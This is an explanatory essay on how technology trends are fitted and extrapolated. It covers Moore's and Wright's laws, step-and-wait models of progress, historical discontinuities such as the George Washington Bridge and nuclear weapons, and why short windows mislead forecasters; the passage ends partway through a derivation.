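# Extrapolating technology trends: jumps, limits and what happens when investment returns fall

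## What a technology trend measures and how it is extended

Trend extrapolation forecasts a technology's cost or performance from its past record. The forecaster fits a line or curve to measurements taken over some years and continues it beyond the last data point. The method needs no theory of why the technology improves, which makes it attractive but also causes most of its problems. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) narrowed 5,498 search results to 25 studies that used the method and checked it against held-out data. They note that success depends on choosing a suitable curve, and they divide growth curves into three families: the exponential, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year; the S-curve, which starts that way but levels off at a ceiling; and the experience curve, which relates cost to the amount produced.

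Computer chips are the best-known example of exponential improvement, but other technologies also improve exponentially. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) examined the costs of 62 technologies, including beer and offshore gas pipelines. They found that all of them behaved roughly similarly, though many improved far more slowly than electronics. Forecasters of artificial intelligence now extend exponential trends too, and the record of older technologies is the main evidence on how far anyone can trust these extrapolations.

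### Drift and doubling time

On an ordinary graph an exponential trend hugs the bottom axis for years and then shoots off the top, and the eye can judge very little from it. A logarithmic scale cures this. Equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A quantity that grows by a constant percentage a year climbs the same distance every year, and its graph is a straight line. A measure of performance or cost that behaves in this way, at least roughly, has a growth trend. In symbols, with $p_0$ for the starting value and $t$ for the years since,

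$$p_t = p_0 e^{\mu t}, \qquad \ln p_t = \ln p_0 + \mu t.$$

The slope $\mu$ is the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the measure. For a cost that is falling, $\mu$ is negative. The doubling time $T$ and the percentage growth per year follow directly:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\mu} \approx \frac{0.693}{\mu}, \qquad \text{yearly growth} = e^{\mu}-1 = 2^{1/T}-1.$$

Doubling every two years therefore means a drift of 0.347 and growth of about 41% a year. (It is less than 50% because the second year's growth builds on the first: 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2.)

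*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of a watt of photovoltaic capacity as about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, a fall by a factor of about 2,330. Dividing the natural logarithm of that factor, 7.75, by 57 years gives a drift of −0.136, which means the price fell by nearly 13% a year and halved about every five years. Since 1980 the average fall has been nearer 10% a year, so the drift depends somewhat on which years one measures. Some technologies do not get cheaper. Over 150 years the inflation-adjusted price of coal varied by a factor of about three with no overall trend, while nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive.

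Compounding makes small differences in doubling time very costly to a forecaster:

| Doubling time | Drift | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.231 | 26% | about 10-fold |
| 24 months | 0.347 | 41% | 32-fold |
| 18 months | 0.462 | 59% | about 100-fold |
| 15 months | 0.555 | 74% | 256-fold |
| 12 months | 0.693 | 100% | about 1,000-fold |

A forecast that assumes a doubling time of 12 months when the true figure is 18 will be off by a factor of about ten after a decade. In general, an error of $\delta$ in the drift multiplies the forecast by $e^{\delta\tau}$ after $\tau$ years, so an error of 0.05 puts a ten-year forecast off by a factor of 1.65.

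There are two common ways to extend a trend. One is to fit a regression line to all the logarithms and continue the line. The other is to start from the latest measurement and add the average yearly change. The two forecasts start in different places if the latest measurement is well off the line. Nagy and colleagues used the regression line to extend the cost of household solar electricity from data that ended in 2009, and their forecast dropped sharply in its first year because recent costs were above the line. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest point because they assume that past shocks persist (the random walk model), and they report better accuracy, especially over short horizons.

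An exponential may not be the right curve for a technology trend. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of data storage, transmission and computing speed, five of them reaching back to the nineteenth century. They rejected a constant growth rate for all six because the doubling times had shrunk. They then fitted four different curves to each series. The curves nearly coincided over the years with data but diverged widely beyond them. One of the better fits was two exponentials with a break between them, but Nagy and colleagues were wary of it because a forecaster who allows one change of trend has no grounds for ruling out another. A straight line on a logarithmic scale is best treated as an approximation that holds for some decades.

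### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best known growth trend, began with an article Gordon Moore published in 1965, when he was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, but with too many components, too many chips come out defective. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) reported that the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest was about 50 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason why the doubling should not continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. His data went back only to 1959, and he later recalled that he had "blindly extrapolated" them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015).

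Growth over the decade was close to Moore's forecast, which he then revised. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20, and finer lines a factor of about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", which meant wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. He thought this cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. After that, growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the 1970s.

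This reasoning is easy to check on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of multiplied factors can be added. Of the sixteen doublings in sixteen years, 4.3 came from chip area, 5 from finer lines and 6.6 from cleverness. Without the cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 21 months, which is close to Moore's round figure.

Moore's law has two original forms, a doubling every year (1965) and a doubling every two years (1975). Farmer and Lafond explain that the often-quoted 18 months refers to the speed of computation, which rose as transistors shrank. Moore also changed what he measured, from the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip in 1965 to the number on the most complex chips on the market in 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the origins of the law, adds that his later data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips,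 so part of the change in slope may have come from the choice of chips. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose unit cost $y$ falls exponentially with time, $y = Be^{-mt}$, where $B$ is the initial cost and $m$ the rate of decline.

### Wright's law

An older rule, from Theodore Wright's study of aircraft in 1936, puts production in the place of the calendar. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, where cumulative production means every unit ever made. With $x$ for cumulative production,

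$$y = Bx^{-w},$$

so each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. The aircraft industry had two names for its version, the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and the "Minus One-third Curve", and RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* uses both. They are the same curve, since $2^{-1/3}$ is 0.79. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate $w$ at 0.38 for solar modules, a cost cut of 23% per doubling, and at 0.85 for transistors, a cut of 44%. The usual justification, which *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) spells out, is that making things gives a firm experience, experience leads to improvements, and improvements lower the cost.

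If that is the mechanism, Moore's law looks like the wrong law, since time by itself teaches nobody anything. Yet on most data the two are indistinguishable, for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production itself grows exponentially, $x = Ae^{gt}$. Solve for $t$ and substitute it into Moore's law:

$$t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{x}{A}$$

$$y = Be^{-mt} = B\left(\frac{x}{A}\right)^{-m/g}$$

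The second line is Wright's law with $w = m/g$. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues find that costs fall at a rate $m$ of 0.121 and cumulative production grows at a rate $g$ of 0.318. The ratio is 0.381, and their direct estimate of $w$ is 0.380. Wind turbines, whose production grew much more erratically, fit less well (0.11 against 0.07). Most products behave more like solar modules, partly because cumulative production smooths out good and bad years. As a result, the two laws forecast about equally well in tests.

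Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production stops growing. At the growth rate in the solar figures, cumulative production equals about three years of current output. If annual output then stays flat for ten years, cumulative production rises 4.2-fold. Moore's law still predicts that the cost will fall to 30% of today's, while Wright's law predicts 58%. Over the following decade, Moore's law predicts a further 70% cut. Wright's law predicts only 19%, because each doubling of cumulative production now takes longer than the one before. If production ceased, Wright's law would predict no further fall in cost.

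Ordinary data seldom settle which law is nearer the truth, because lower prices also raise sales, so the causation may run the other way. The Second World War came close to an experiment because military need, far more than price, determined what the United States ordered. Production first rose and then declined, as a seminar abstract from INET Oxford explains, so time and experience no longer moved together. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found that time and experience both mattered, in roughly similar proportions. That split is an average over wartime goods and may not apply to solar cells or chips. It suggests, however, that a technology that loses its buyers would keep improving, but more slowly. Lafond and colleagues also cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that improved significantly with little accumulated production experience.

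### Choosing the measure

A technology can be measured in several ways, and each measure has its own drift. Moore's 1965 article predicted that the number of components on the cheapest chip would double every year, but that the cost per component would fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every 18 months. The gap between measures is wider for hard disks. The Computer History Museum's *2015* gives their storage density as 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 and 1 trillion in 2015, a doubling every two years. Their speed improved far more slowly, because a disk has to turn and an arm has to move across it. Nagy and colleagues say that no single number captures a technology's performance, and they settle for inflation-adjusted unit cost because it is available for many products. Even then, the unit may change, because a transistor inside a modern chip is a different product from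 the separate transistors of the 1950s.

Price-performance combines cost and performance by measuring how much performance one unit of money buys. A computer that doubles in speed while its price halves has improved fourfold on this measure. This matters when spending is rising, because a record for raw speed may only mean that somebody paid for a larger machine.

The frontier is the best performance that any product or system has reached so far, so it can never go down. For their 2011 study, Nagy and colleagues kept only the data points that no earlier point had beaten, which gave them a sequence of world records. This is convenient when data are patchy, because researchers need to find only the best machines. But a terrible year for an industry looks the same in such a series as a year that merely brought no record. An average, such as the average selling price of solar modules, can rise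 or fall and shows what buyers paid, although it may lag well behind what the best laboratory can do.

Finally, some measures have a ceiling built into their units. Moore wrote in 1965 that nothing fundamental prevented a yield of 100%, where yield is the share of chips that work. Yield can't go higher than that, so its graph must flatten as it approaches 100%, even if engineers are as productive as ever. The number of components on a chip has no such ceiling in its definition, but any test that scores an AI system out of 100 does. Counting failures instead sometimes helps. When a success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, it gains 9 points and then only 0.9, but the failure rate falls tenfold each time.

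### Four ways a trend can mislead

A forecast can be wrong even when it uses a sensible measure and a long record. Progress can come in steps, so a slope measured just after a jump, or during a long wait for one, will be wrong. Random variation can produce several good or bad years in a row. Particular methods reach technical limits, as Moore expected of circuit cleverness, and a long trend then continues only if new methods take over; *The real cost of sequencing* describes the chip trend as a series of overlapping S-curves. Funding can also stop. The same article cites Rock's law, which says that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, the cost rises nearly sixfold in a decade and a thousandfold in forty years, and investors will pay it only while they expect a profit from the next generation of chips. Any of these can make the trend look flatter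 on a chart of the last three or four years. A wait between steps or a run of bad years leaves the underlying trend unchanged, while a technical limit or a loss of funding can slow it permanently.

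## How progress arrives in steps, and how large the steps are

In most technologies, the best performance achieved so far stays flat for a time and then jumps. Over decades these jumps can add up to a steady growth trend, but a period of only a few years may contain none. How much error this adds to a forecast depends on the size of the jumps and the time between them.

### Why the frontier stands still

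Buyers get improvements to a product in batches, even if engineers make them every week. Each change requires redesign and testing, which cost about the same whether the improvement is small or large. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a redesign that costs $100,000. This adds $10 to the cost of each unit if the manufacturer makes 10,000 units, and ten cents if it makes a million. At small volumes, a manufacturer therefore saves money by releasing several improvements together as a new generation. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) reports that production constraints, agreements between competitors and regulation can also keep the best product on the market unchanged for years.

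Some improvements are indivisible. A bridge, a chip factory or a transatlantic telegraph cable is useless until it is complete. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how an Atlantic cable snapped in 1865 after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The end sank, and it took a new company and another year to complete the link.

Steps also come from new designs that replace old ones. Liquid crystal monitors first beat cathode ray tubes on screen resolution in 1996. The tubes regained the lead for a few years and then lost it for good in 2001, as Sood and colleagues describe. Liquid crystal displays had existed since 1967, but their early progress doesn't show in the trend in the best monitor resolution, because the tubes were still ahead.

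Finally, a frontier contains only records, and records become rarer even when nothing else changes. Suppose an industry releases 100 models that are equally good on average and differ only by luck. The second model has a chance of 1/2 of being the best so far, the third a chance of 1/3, and so on. The expected number of records is therefore

$$1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{100} \approx 5.2.$$

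On average, about 2.9 of these records fall among the first ten models and only 2.3 among the other ninety. A graph of the frontier would rise in steps, with longer and longer waits between them, even though nobody had learned anything. Steps on a graph of records are therefore weak evidence about how engineers make progress.

### The Step And Wait model

In 2005, Sood and Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's summary, they found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement in between, instead of following a single S-curve. In 2012, Sood, Tellis and two colleagues based a forecasting model, Step And Wait, on this finding.

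Sood and colleagues fitted it to 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance (for lamps, light per watt) of any product on sale each year. They counted any improvement, however small, as a step.

The model has two parts. The Step submodel predicts $J$, the rise in the logarithm of performance at the next step, and the Wait submodel predicts $T$, the number of years until that step. With $i$ for the technology and $j$ for the step, the expected values are

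$$E(J_{ij}) = M a_i\, e^{\,rT_{ij}+\dots}, \qquad E(T_{i,j+1}) = K b_i\, e^{\,sJ_{ij}+\dots}$$

Here $a_i$ reflects how large the steps of technology $i$ usually are, and $b_i$ reflects how long its waits usually last. All technologies share the constants $M$ and $K$. If $r$ is positive, a longer wait leads to a larger step, and if $s$ is positive, a larger step leads to a longer wait. The dots stand for other explanatory variables, such as the number of competing technologies. Actual steps and waits follow gamma distributions around these averages, which allow only positive values and can have a long tail of large values.

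A single technology may have taken only three or four steps, too few for a reliable average. The model therefore borrows from the other technologies. Without the explanatory variables, its prediction for the next step simplifies to a weighted average:

$$\hat{J}_i = \frac{(\alpha-1)\,m + nM\,\bar{J}_i}{(\alpha-1)+nM}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the typical step across all technologies, $\bar{J}_i$ is the average of the $n$ steps that technology $i$ has taken so far, and $\alpha$ is larger when the technologies are more alike. The estimated step for a new technology ($n=0$) is $m$, and it moves toward the technology's own average as $n$ grows. Waits are estimated in the same way.

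Over a long period the number of steps is roughly the time elapsed divided by the average wait, so the long-run growth rate is the average step divided by the average wait:

$$\mu = \frac{E(J)}{E(T)}$$

This is the drift of the growth trend. Five of the 25 technologies show how differently the same ratio can come about:

| Technology | Average step (log) | As a factor | Average wait | Growth rate (log, per year) |
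|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 0.11 | 1.12 | 19.7 years | 0.01 |
| Optical disks | 1.28 | 3.6 | 10.8 years | 0.12 |
| Cathode ray tube monitors | 0.38 | 1.46 | 3.6 years | 0.10 |
| Magnetic storage | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.25 years | 0.28 |
| Fibre-optic cables | 2.19 | 8.9 | 1.9 years | 1.16 |

Magnetic storage improved in steps three times as large (on the logarithmic scale) and sixteen times as frequent as those of incandescent lamps. A forecaster could mistake its path for a smooth curve. Optical disks and cathode ray tubes had nearly the same growth rate, but a ten-year record would normally contain two or three steps for the tubes and might contain none for the disks.

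Across the 25 technologies, step size and waiting time had a slightly negative correlation (−0.32), so longer waits did not generally bring larger steps. This is one reason growth rates differ so much. Recent technologies tended to improve in larger steps after shorter waits. Technologies with many competitors improved in smaller steps after longer waits, perhaps because money and researchers were spread more thinly. That result applies to each technology separately. The frontier of a whole market rises whenever any competitor takes the lead, so it can rise often even when each technology improves rarely.

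These averages are rough. For fibre-optic cables, the ratio of step size to waiting time implies that performance more than tripled every year, but an exponential fitted to the same data gives a growth rate of 0.44, or about 55% a year. Sood and colleagues also assume that nothing improves between steps, and they had no data on research spending.

### What a five-year test can show

To compare their model with others, Sood and colleagues set aside the last five years of data for each technology and forecast them from the earlier years. They averaged the absolute error over the five years and took the median over the technologies. Without explanatory variables, the results were as follows:

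| Forecast | Median error (log) | Typical factor by which it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |

Surprisingly, a flat line drawn from the last data point (second row) easily beat the exponential, and it beat every other model in the test except Step And Wait. Taken literally, this would mean the best simple forecast for a technology is that it will stop improving.

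This is because five years is a short time for these technologies. Sood and colleagues estimate that the median technology goes 4.5 years between steps, and that 11 of the 25 go more than five. Suppose that steps arrive at random, once every five years on average. A five-year test then has an $e^{-1}$, or 37%, chance of containing no steps, in which case a flat-line forecast is exactly right. Over twenty years the chance falls to $e^{-4}$, or 2%. The median growth rate in the sample is 0.15, which compounds to a twentyfold improvement in twenty years, and the flat line would miss all of it. A short test mainly measures how well a forecast predicts the gaps between steps, and it can neither confirm nor refute a trend that appears over decades.

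Taking the median has a similar effect, because it doesn't reflect how badly a forecast fails on the technologies that do jump. When Sood and colleagues added the explanatory variables, the median error of Step And Wait fell to 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the exponential. But averaging the errors they list for each technology gives 0.41 for Step And Wait and 0.42 for the exponential. Step And Wait was almost perfect on five technologies, including arc lamps and optical disks. It was off by a factor of about four for LED lighting and laser printers, and by a factor of five for magneto-optical disks, though the exponential also did badly on these three.

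Step And Wait is therefore better than an exponential at forecasting no change, but it is no more accurate on average once large misses count in full. That may be enough for a manager choosing next year's components, but the model is much less useful to someone who has to prepare for a large step.

### Steps in the electronics catalogues

M'Hamdi and Jeong had far more data: 1.74 million product records from the combined catalogues of DigiKey and Mouser, two large distributors of electronic components. They tracked individual capabilities, each a single numerical property of one kind of component, such as the clock frequency of memory chips. For each year they took the value that only the best 1% of products exceeded, and defined the frontier as the highest such value so far. They counted a rise of at least 26% (0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale) as an advance.

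They first studied 29 hand-picked capabilities. Advances came in 63 episodes, meaning unbroken runs of years with an advance in each, and 49 of them (77.8%) lasted a single year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the threshold from about 12% to 100%. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79.3% of the total gain on average.

The 79.3% is weaker evidence of sudden progress than it appears, because the windows were not selected at random. Each had to begin with an advance, so its first year was unusually good by construction, while the next two could be good or bad. The figure could therefore be high even if progress never paused. Suppose every year brings some gain, the gains vary randomly according to an exponential distribution, and the average gain is half of what counts as an advance. The first year of a qualifying window would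 then supply about 63% of the window's gain, compared with one third under steady growth, so selection alone can raise the figure by 30 percentage points.

A second calculation accounts for the rest. Suppose that a capability advances with the same probability $p$ every year, whatever happened the year before, that all advances are equally large, and that nothing improves in between. An episode lasts one year if no advance follows in the next year, which has probability $1-p$. The observed 77.8% then implies that $p$ is 0.222. A window has no further advance with probability $(1-p)^2$, one with probability $2p(1-p)$ and two with probability $p^2$, and the first year supplies all, half or a third of the gain. The expected share is

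$$(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{3}p^2 = 0.605+0.173+0.016 = 0.794.$$

This is almost exactly the figure that M'Hamdi and Jeong report, so their second statistic adds very little to their first. Both are what we would expect if isolated advances arrived at random. They are evidence against smooth growth, but not evidence that a special mechanism makes progress alternate between long calms and short bursts. M'Hamdi and Jeong write that such a claim would need comparisons with smooth progress and with rare random events. They also warn that a cumulative best rises in steps by definition, and that gaps in the catalogues can make several years of gains appear in a single year.

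If advances arrive at random, forecasting their dates should be hard. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested this on 204 capabilities. Their basic model used only the history of the frontier, such as its recent growth and the time since the last advance. A larger model added twenty facts about the products on sale and their makers, such as how many manufacturers competed near the top and how fast the runner-up was closing the gap. Both models forecast each year from 2005 to 2023 using only earlier data.

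The extra facts made the forecasts worse. M'Hamdi and Jeong scored each model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen year with an advance above a year without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score fell by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074) and in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. It gave an advance a 30% to 40% chance in 40 cases, but an advance followed in only four.

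Even the basic model seems to have had little predictive value. Its mean squared error, counting an advance as 1 and no advance as 0, was 0.0980. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, or 10.9%, and forecasting 10.9% every time would have scored 0.0975. That comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because nobody knew the exact rate beforehand, but it suggests that little could be predicted beyond the average frequency of advances. The result applies to catalogue data, which contain no prices, sales figures or research budgets, and those might well give earlier warning.

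M'Hamdi and Jeong also found no sign that an advance becomes more likely as the time since the last one grows. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and they could not distinguish it from chance once they allowed for slow changes in the rate of advances. On this evidence, several flat years at a component's frontier are not a reason to conclude that a step is overdue or that progress has ended.

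### Measuring a jump in years

A few steps in history were so large that the earlier trend gave no hint of them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies partly to judge how abruptly AI might advance, spent several years collecting such cases. It measures a jump by how long the old trend would have taken to achieve the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. For a trend that had been growing by a fixed amount $r$ a year, the size of a discontinuity in years is

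$$D = \frac{p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}}}{r} - \Delta t,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous record. A jump of at least ten years counts as a discontinuity, and a jump of at least a hundred as a large one.

The record span of suspension bridges is an example of progress that arrived in a large step. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the longest span as 176 metres in 1826 and 564 metres in 1929, an average gain of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge opened in New York with a span of 1,067 metres, according to Monash University's *George Washington Bridge*. The gain of 503 metres would have taken 134 years at the old rate. It came two years after the previous record, so the bridge was about 132 years ahead of the trend, which is the size of the discontinuity.

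The answer depends heavily on the curve. If the span had been growing by a constant percentage instead, its drift was $\ln(564/176)/103$, or 0.0113 a year. The formula becomes

$$D = \frac{\ln(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})}{\mu} - \Delta t = \frac{0.638}{0.0113}-2 \approx 54 \text{ years}.$$

The same bridge is now a moderate discontinuity, and nothing in two data points from before 1931 can settle which curve was right.

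Because AI Impacts subtracts $\Delta t$, its measure counts only progress beyond catching up with the trend. In the Step And Wait model, an average step is worth as many years of progress as an average wait lasts, so an average step after an average wait has a size of zero. Incandescent lamps, for example, could go twenty years without improving and then catch up at once without causing a discontinuity.

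Measuring jumps in years of progress also means that a fast-moving field needs a much larger improvement to achieve one. Where performance grows by 1% a year, a product that is 10% better than the trend is about ten years ahead. Where performance doubles every two years, a product must be 32 times better than the trend to be ten years ahead. A fast trend with no discontinuities can therefore still have large steps. A sudden fourfold improvement would matter a great deal to a chip buyer, but at that rate it amounts to only four years of progress.

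### The ten largest cases

Grace reports on 37 trends (her summary counts 38). The project turned up 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. In 48 of them the earlier data were too noisy or too sparse for the jump to be remarkable. The other 15 were what the project calls robust, meaning that a researcher judged the break with the past trend to be clear. Five of these were worth between ten and a hundred years of progress, and ten were worth more than a hundred:

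| Event | Measure | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 m to 62.5 m |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Largest ship | About five times the weight of any earlier ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time for a short message to cross | Over a week to less than a day |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Time for a short message to cross | Large enough to make the first jump almost invisible on the graph |
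| Paris Gun, First World War | Greatest altitude reached | About 1 mile to 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About four times the fastest liner |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 564 m to 1,067 m |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power relative to the same weight of TNT | About 2 to about 4,500 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York | 14 hours to 24 minutes |
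| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | About 30 K to over 90 K |

Several of these jumps happened because a technology had to cross a threshold before it counted. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest liners of the time. If it could have flown the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic, it would have beaten the trend by about six years at most. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, by which time they were several times faster, so a single flight added sixteen years of steady improvement to the record.

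The ballistic missile is a purer example. It flies unpowered for most of its journey, so its range depends on its speed when the engines cut out. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, which was hundreds of years ahead of the trend for aircraft. Any ballistic missile that crossed the ocean in the 1950s therefore had to break the trend. Someone who tracked rocket speeds as well as ocean-crossing speeds could have seen the jump coming.

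Two other jumps came from new physics. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years when nuclear fission offered a far more concentrated source of energy. A fission bomb also needs a critical mass of material, so it could not start small and improve gradually, and the United States spent $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) developing it. In superconductors, researchers thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 K, until two physicists tried ceramics instead of metal alloys.

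The George Washington Bridge could be so long because its engineer, Othmar Ammann, used a bolder design. He relied on a new theory that long decks need less stiffening, and built a deck about 350 times as long as it was thick, when the usual ratio was 60. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge*, his approach to stiffening saved nearly $10 million.

In other cases, the jump may have come mainly from new demand. Grace suggests that the German army could have built a gun like the Paris Gun earlier but had no reason to. The gun carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and could hit nothing smaller than a city, and its purpose was to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. Trends in measures such as gun range and ship size depend on demand as much as on technical ability.

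Grace distinguishes features of products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from measures of what people ultimately want. The 16 product features had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, and the 22 other measures had 0.7. For example, AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per kilogram, but finds no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. The difference may arise because an engineer can usually push one feature very far by giving up others, whereas a measure that includes the cost leaves less room for such trades. The evidence for this is thin, because only three of the measures captured overall value, and those were hard to assess.

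### How common large jumps are

Across the trends, Grace found about one large robust discontinuity per thousand years of data, which would imply a 1% chance of one in any decade. About a third of the trends had at least one, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

These figures don't represent ordinary technologies, because the researchers looked specifically for jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts says the cases are likely to be heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. However, its searches also missed some jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an earlier AI Impacts page, had counted only about five verified jumps of more than ten years, and Grace reports that the larger investigation found many where nobody had expected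 them. The percentages are best read as rough upper limits for a typical trend, and as good evidence that very large jumps happen.

The size of a jump also depends on how the earlier trend is fitted. The researchers chose by eye where each trend began, and they used a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly required another curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of either usual curve. But the size of British warships, which served as the earlier trend, had been rising faster than exponentially, along a curve that headed for infinity in the late 1860s. The ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The results for bridges are also uncertain, though less extreme. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* counts eight discontinuities, five of which remain under slightly different extrapolations, while Grace considers only the George Washington Bridge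 clearly out of line.

Missing data can also create an apparent jump, because several small steps look like one large step if the records in between are lost. Grace expects that closer study might change the list of ten by one or two entries, and would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

### What follows a jump

After a jump, a forecaster has to decide whether the old drift will resume from the new level. Sometimes the jump turns out to be the start of faster growth. Within a year or so of the 1987 superconductor, related materials had raised the record to about 125 K. The brightest artificial light had been growing by about half a percent a year until argon flashes appeared in 1943, a jump that AI Impacts (2015) puts at roughly 1,000 years of progress. Over the next 65 years, which were mostly the age of the laser, it grew by an average of 90% a year. (Grace does not count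 this jump among the ten because the earlier trend was unclear.)

Grace found sharp changes in growth rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. It is also weaker evidence about future trends than it seems, because part of the pattern results from the method. AI Impacts generally accepts a new, faster trend only from its third data point, so the first points of a sudden acceleration tend to count as jumps above the old trend.

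Some jumps were followed by long periods without a new record. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. The Egyptians followed the Pyramid of Djoser with four more record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the last of them 146.5 metres high, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

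## Why a steady long-run trend looks erratic over five to ten years

Records often stand for five or ten years. Two simple models show how common such slow periods should be when the long-run trend stays the same. One has rare steps and the other has a small shock every year, but in both, the spread in measured growth shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of years.

### Equal steps at random times

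Since progress often comes in steps, suppose that a technology's performance doubles with each step, and that steps arrive at random, once every five years on average. Every year then carries the same chance of a step, however long the wait has been. With $\lambda$ for the average number of steps per year (here 0.2), the chance of exactly $k$ steps in $T$ years follows the Poisson distribution:

$$P(k) = e^{-\lambda T}\,\frac{(\lambda T)^k}{k!}$$

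The average number of steps is $\lambda T$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\lambda T}$. A ten-year window therefore holds 2 steps, give or take 1.4:

| Steps in ten years | Probability | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | none |
| 1 | 27% | 2-fold |
| 2 | 27% | 4-fold |
| 3 | 18% | 8-fold |
| 4 or more | 14% | 16-fold or more |

An observer who saw only one decade would be about as likely to conclude that the technology had stopped improving as that it was doubling every two and a half years. Five-year windows are even less reliable, since 37% contain no step, 37% contain one, and 26% contain two or more.

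If steps arrive independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year and each adds $J$ to the logarithm of performance, the growth rate measured over $T$ years has a mean of $J\lambda$ and a standard deviation of $J\sqrt{\lambda/T}$. The standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{\lambda T}$ of the mean. With one step every five years on average, that is 71% for a ten-year window, 32% for fifty years and 22% for a century. Halving this percentage takes four times as many years of data.

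Real steps also differ in size, which widens the spread. The increase is 41% if the sizes follow an exponential distribution. The spread narrows if steps come at more regular intervals than they would by chance.

### A random shock every year

The random walk with drift, which Farmer and Lafond use to describe the costs of technologies, needs no steps. With $y_t$ for the logarithm of the cost in year $t$,

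$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the drift and $n_t$ is a random shock. The shocks follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $K$, the volatility. Adding up $T$ years and dividing by $T$ gives the growth that an observer would measure:

$$\frac{y_T-y_0}{T} = \mu + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} n_i$$

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the sum has a standard deviation of $K\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $T$ leaves $K/\sqrt{T}$.

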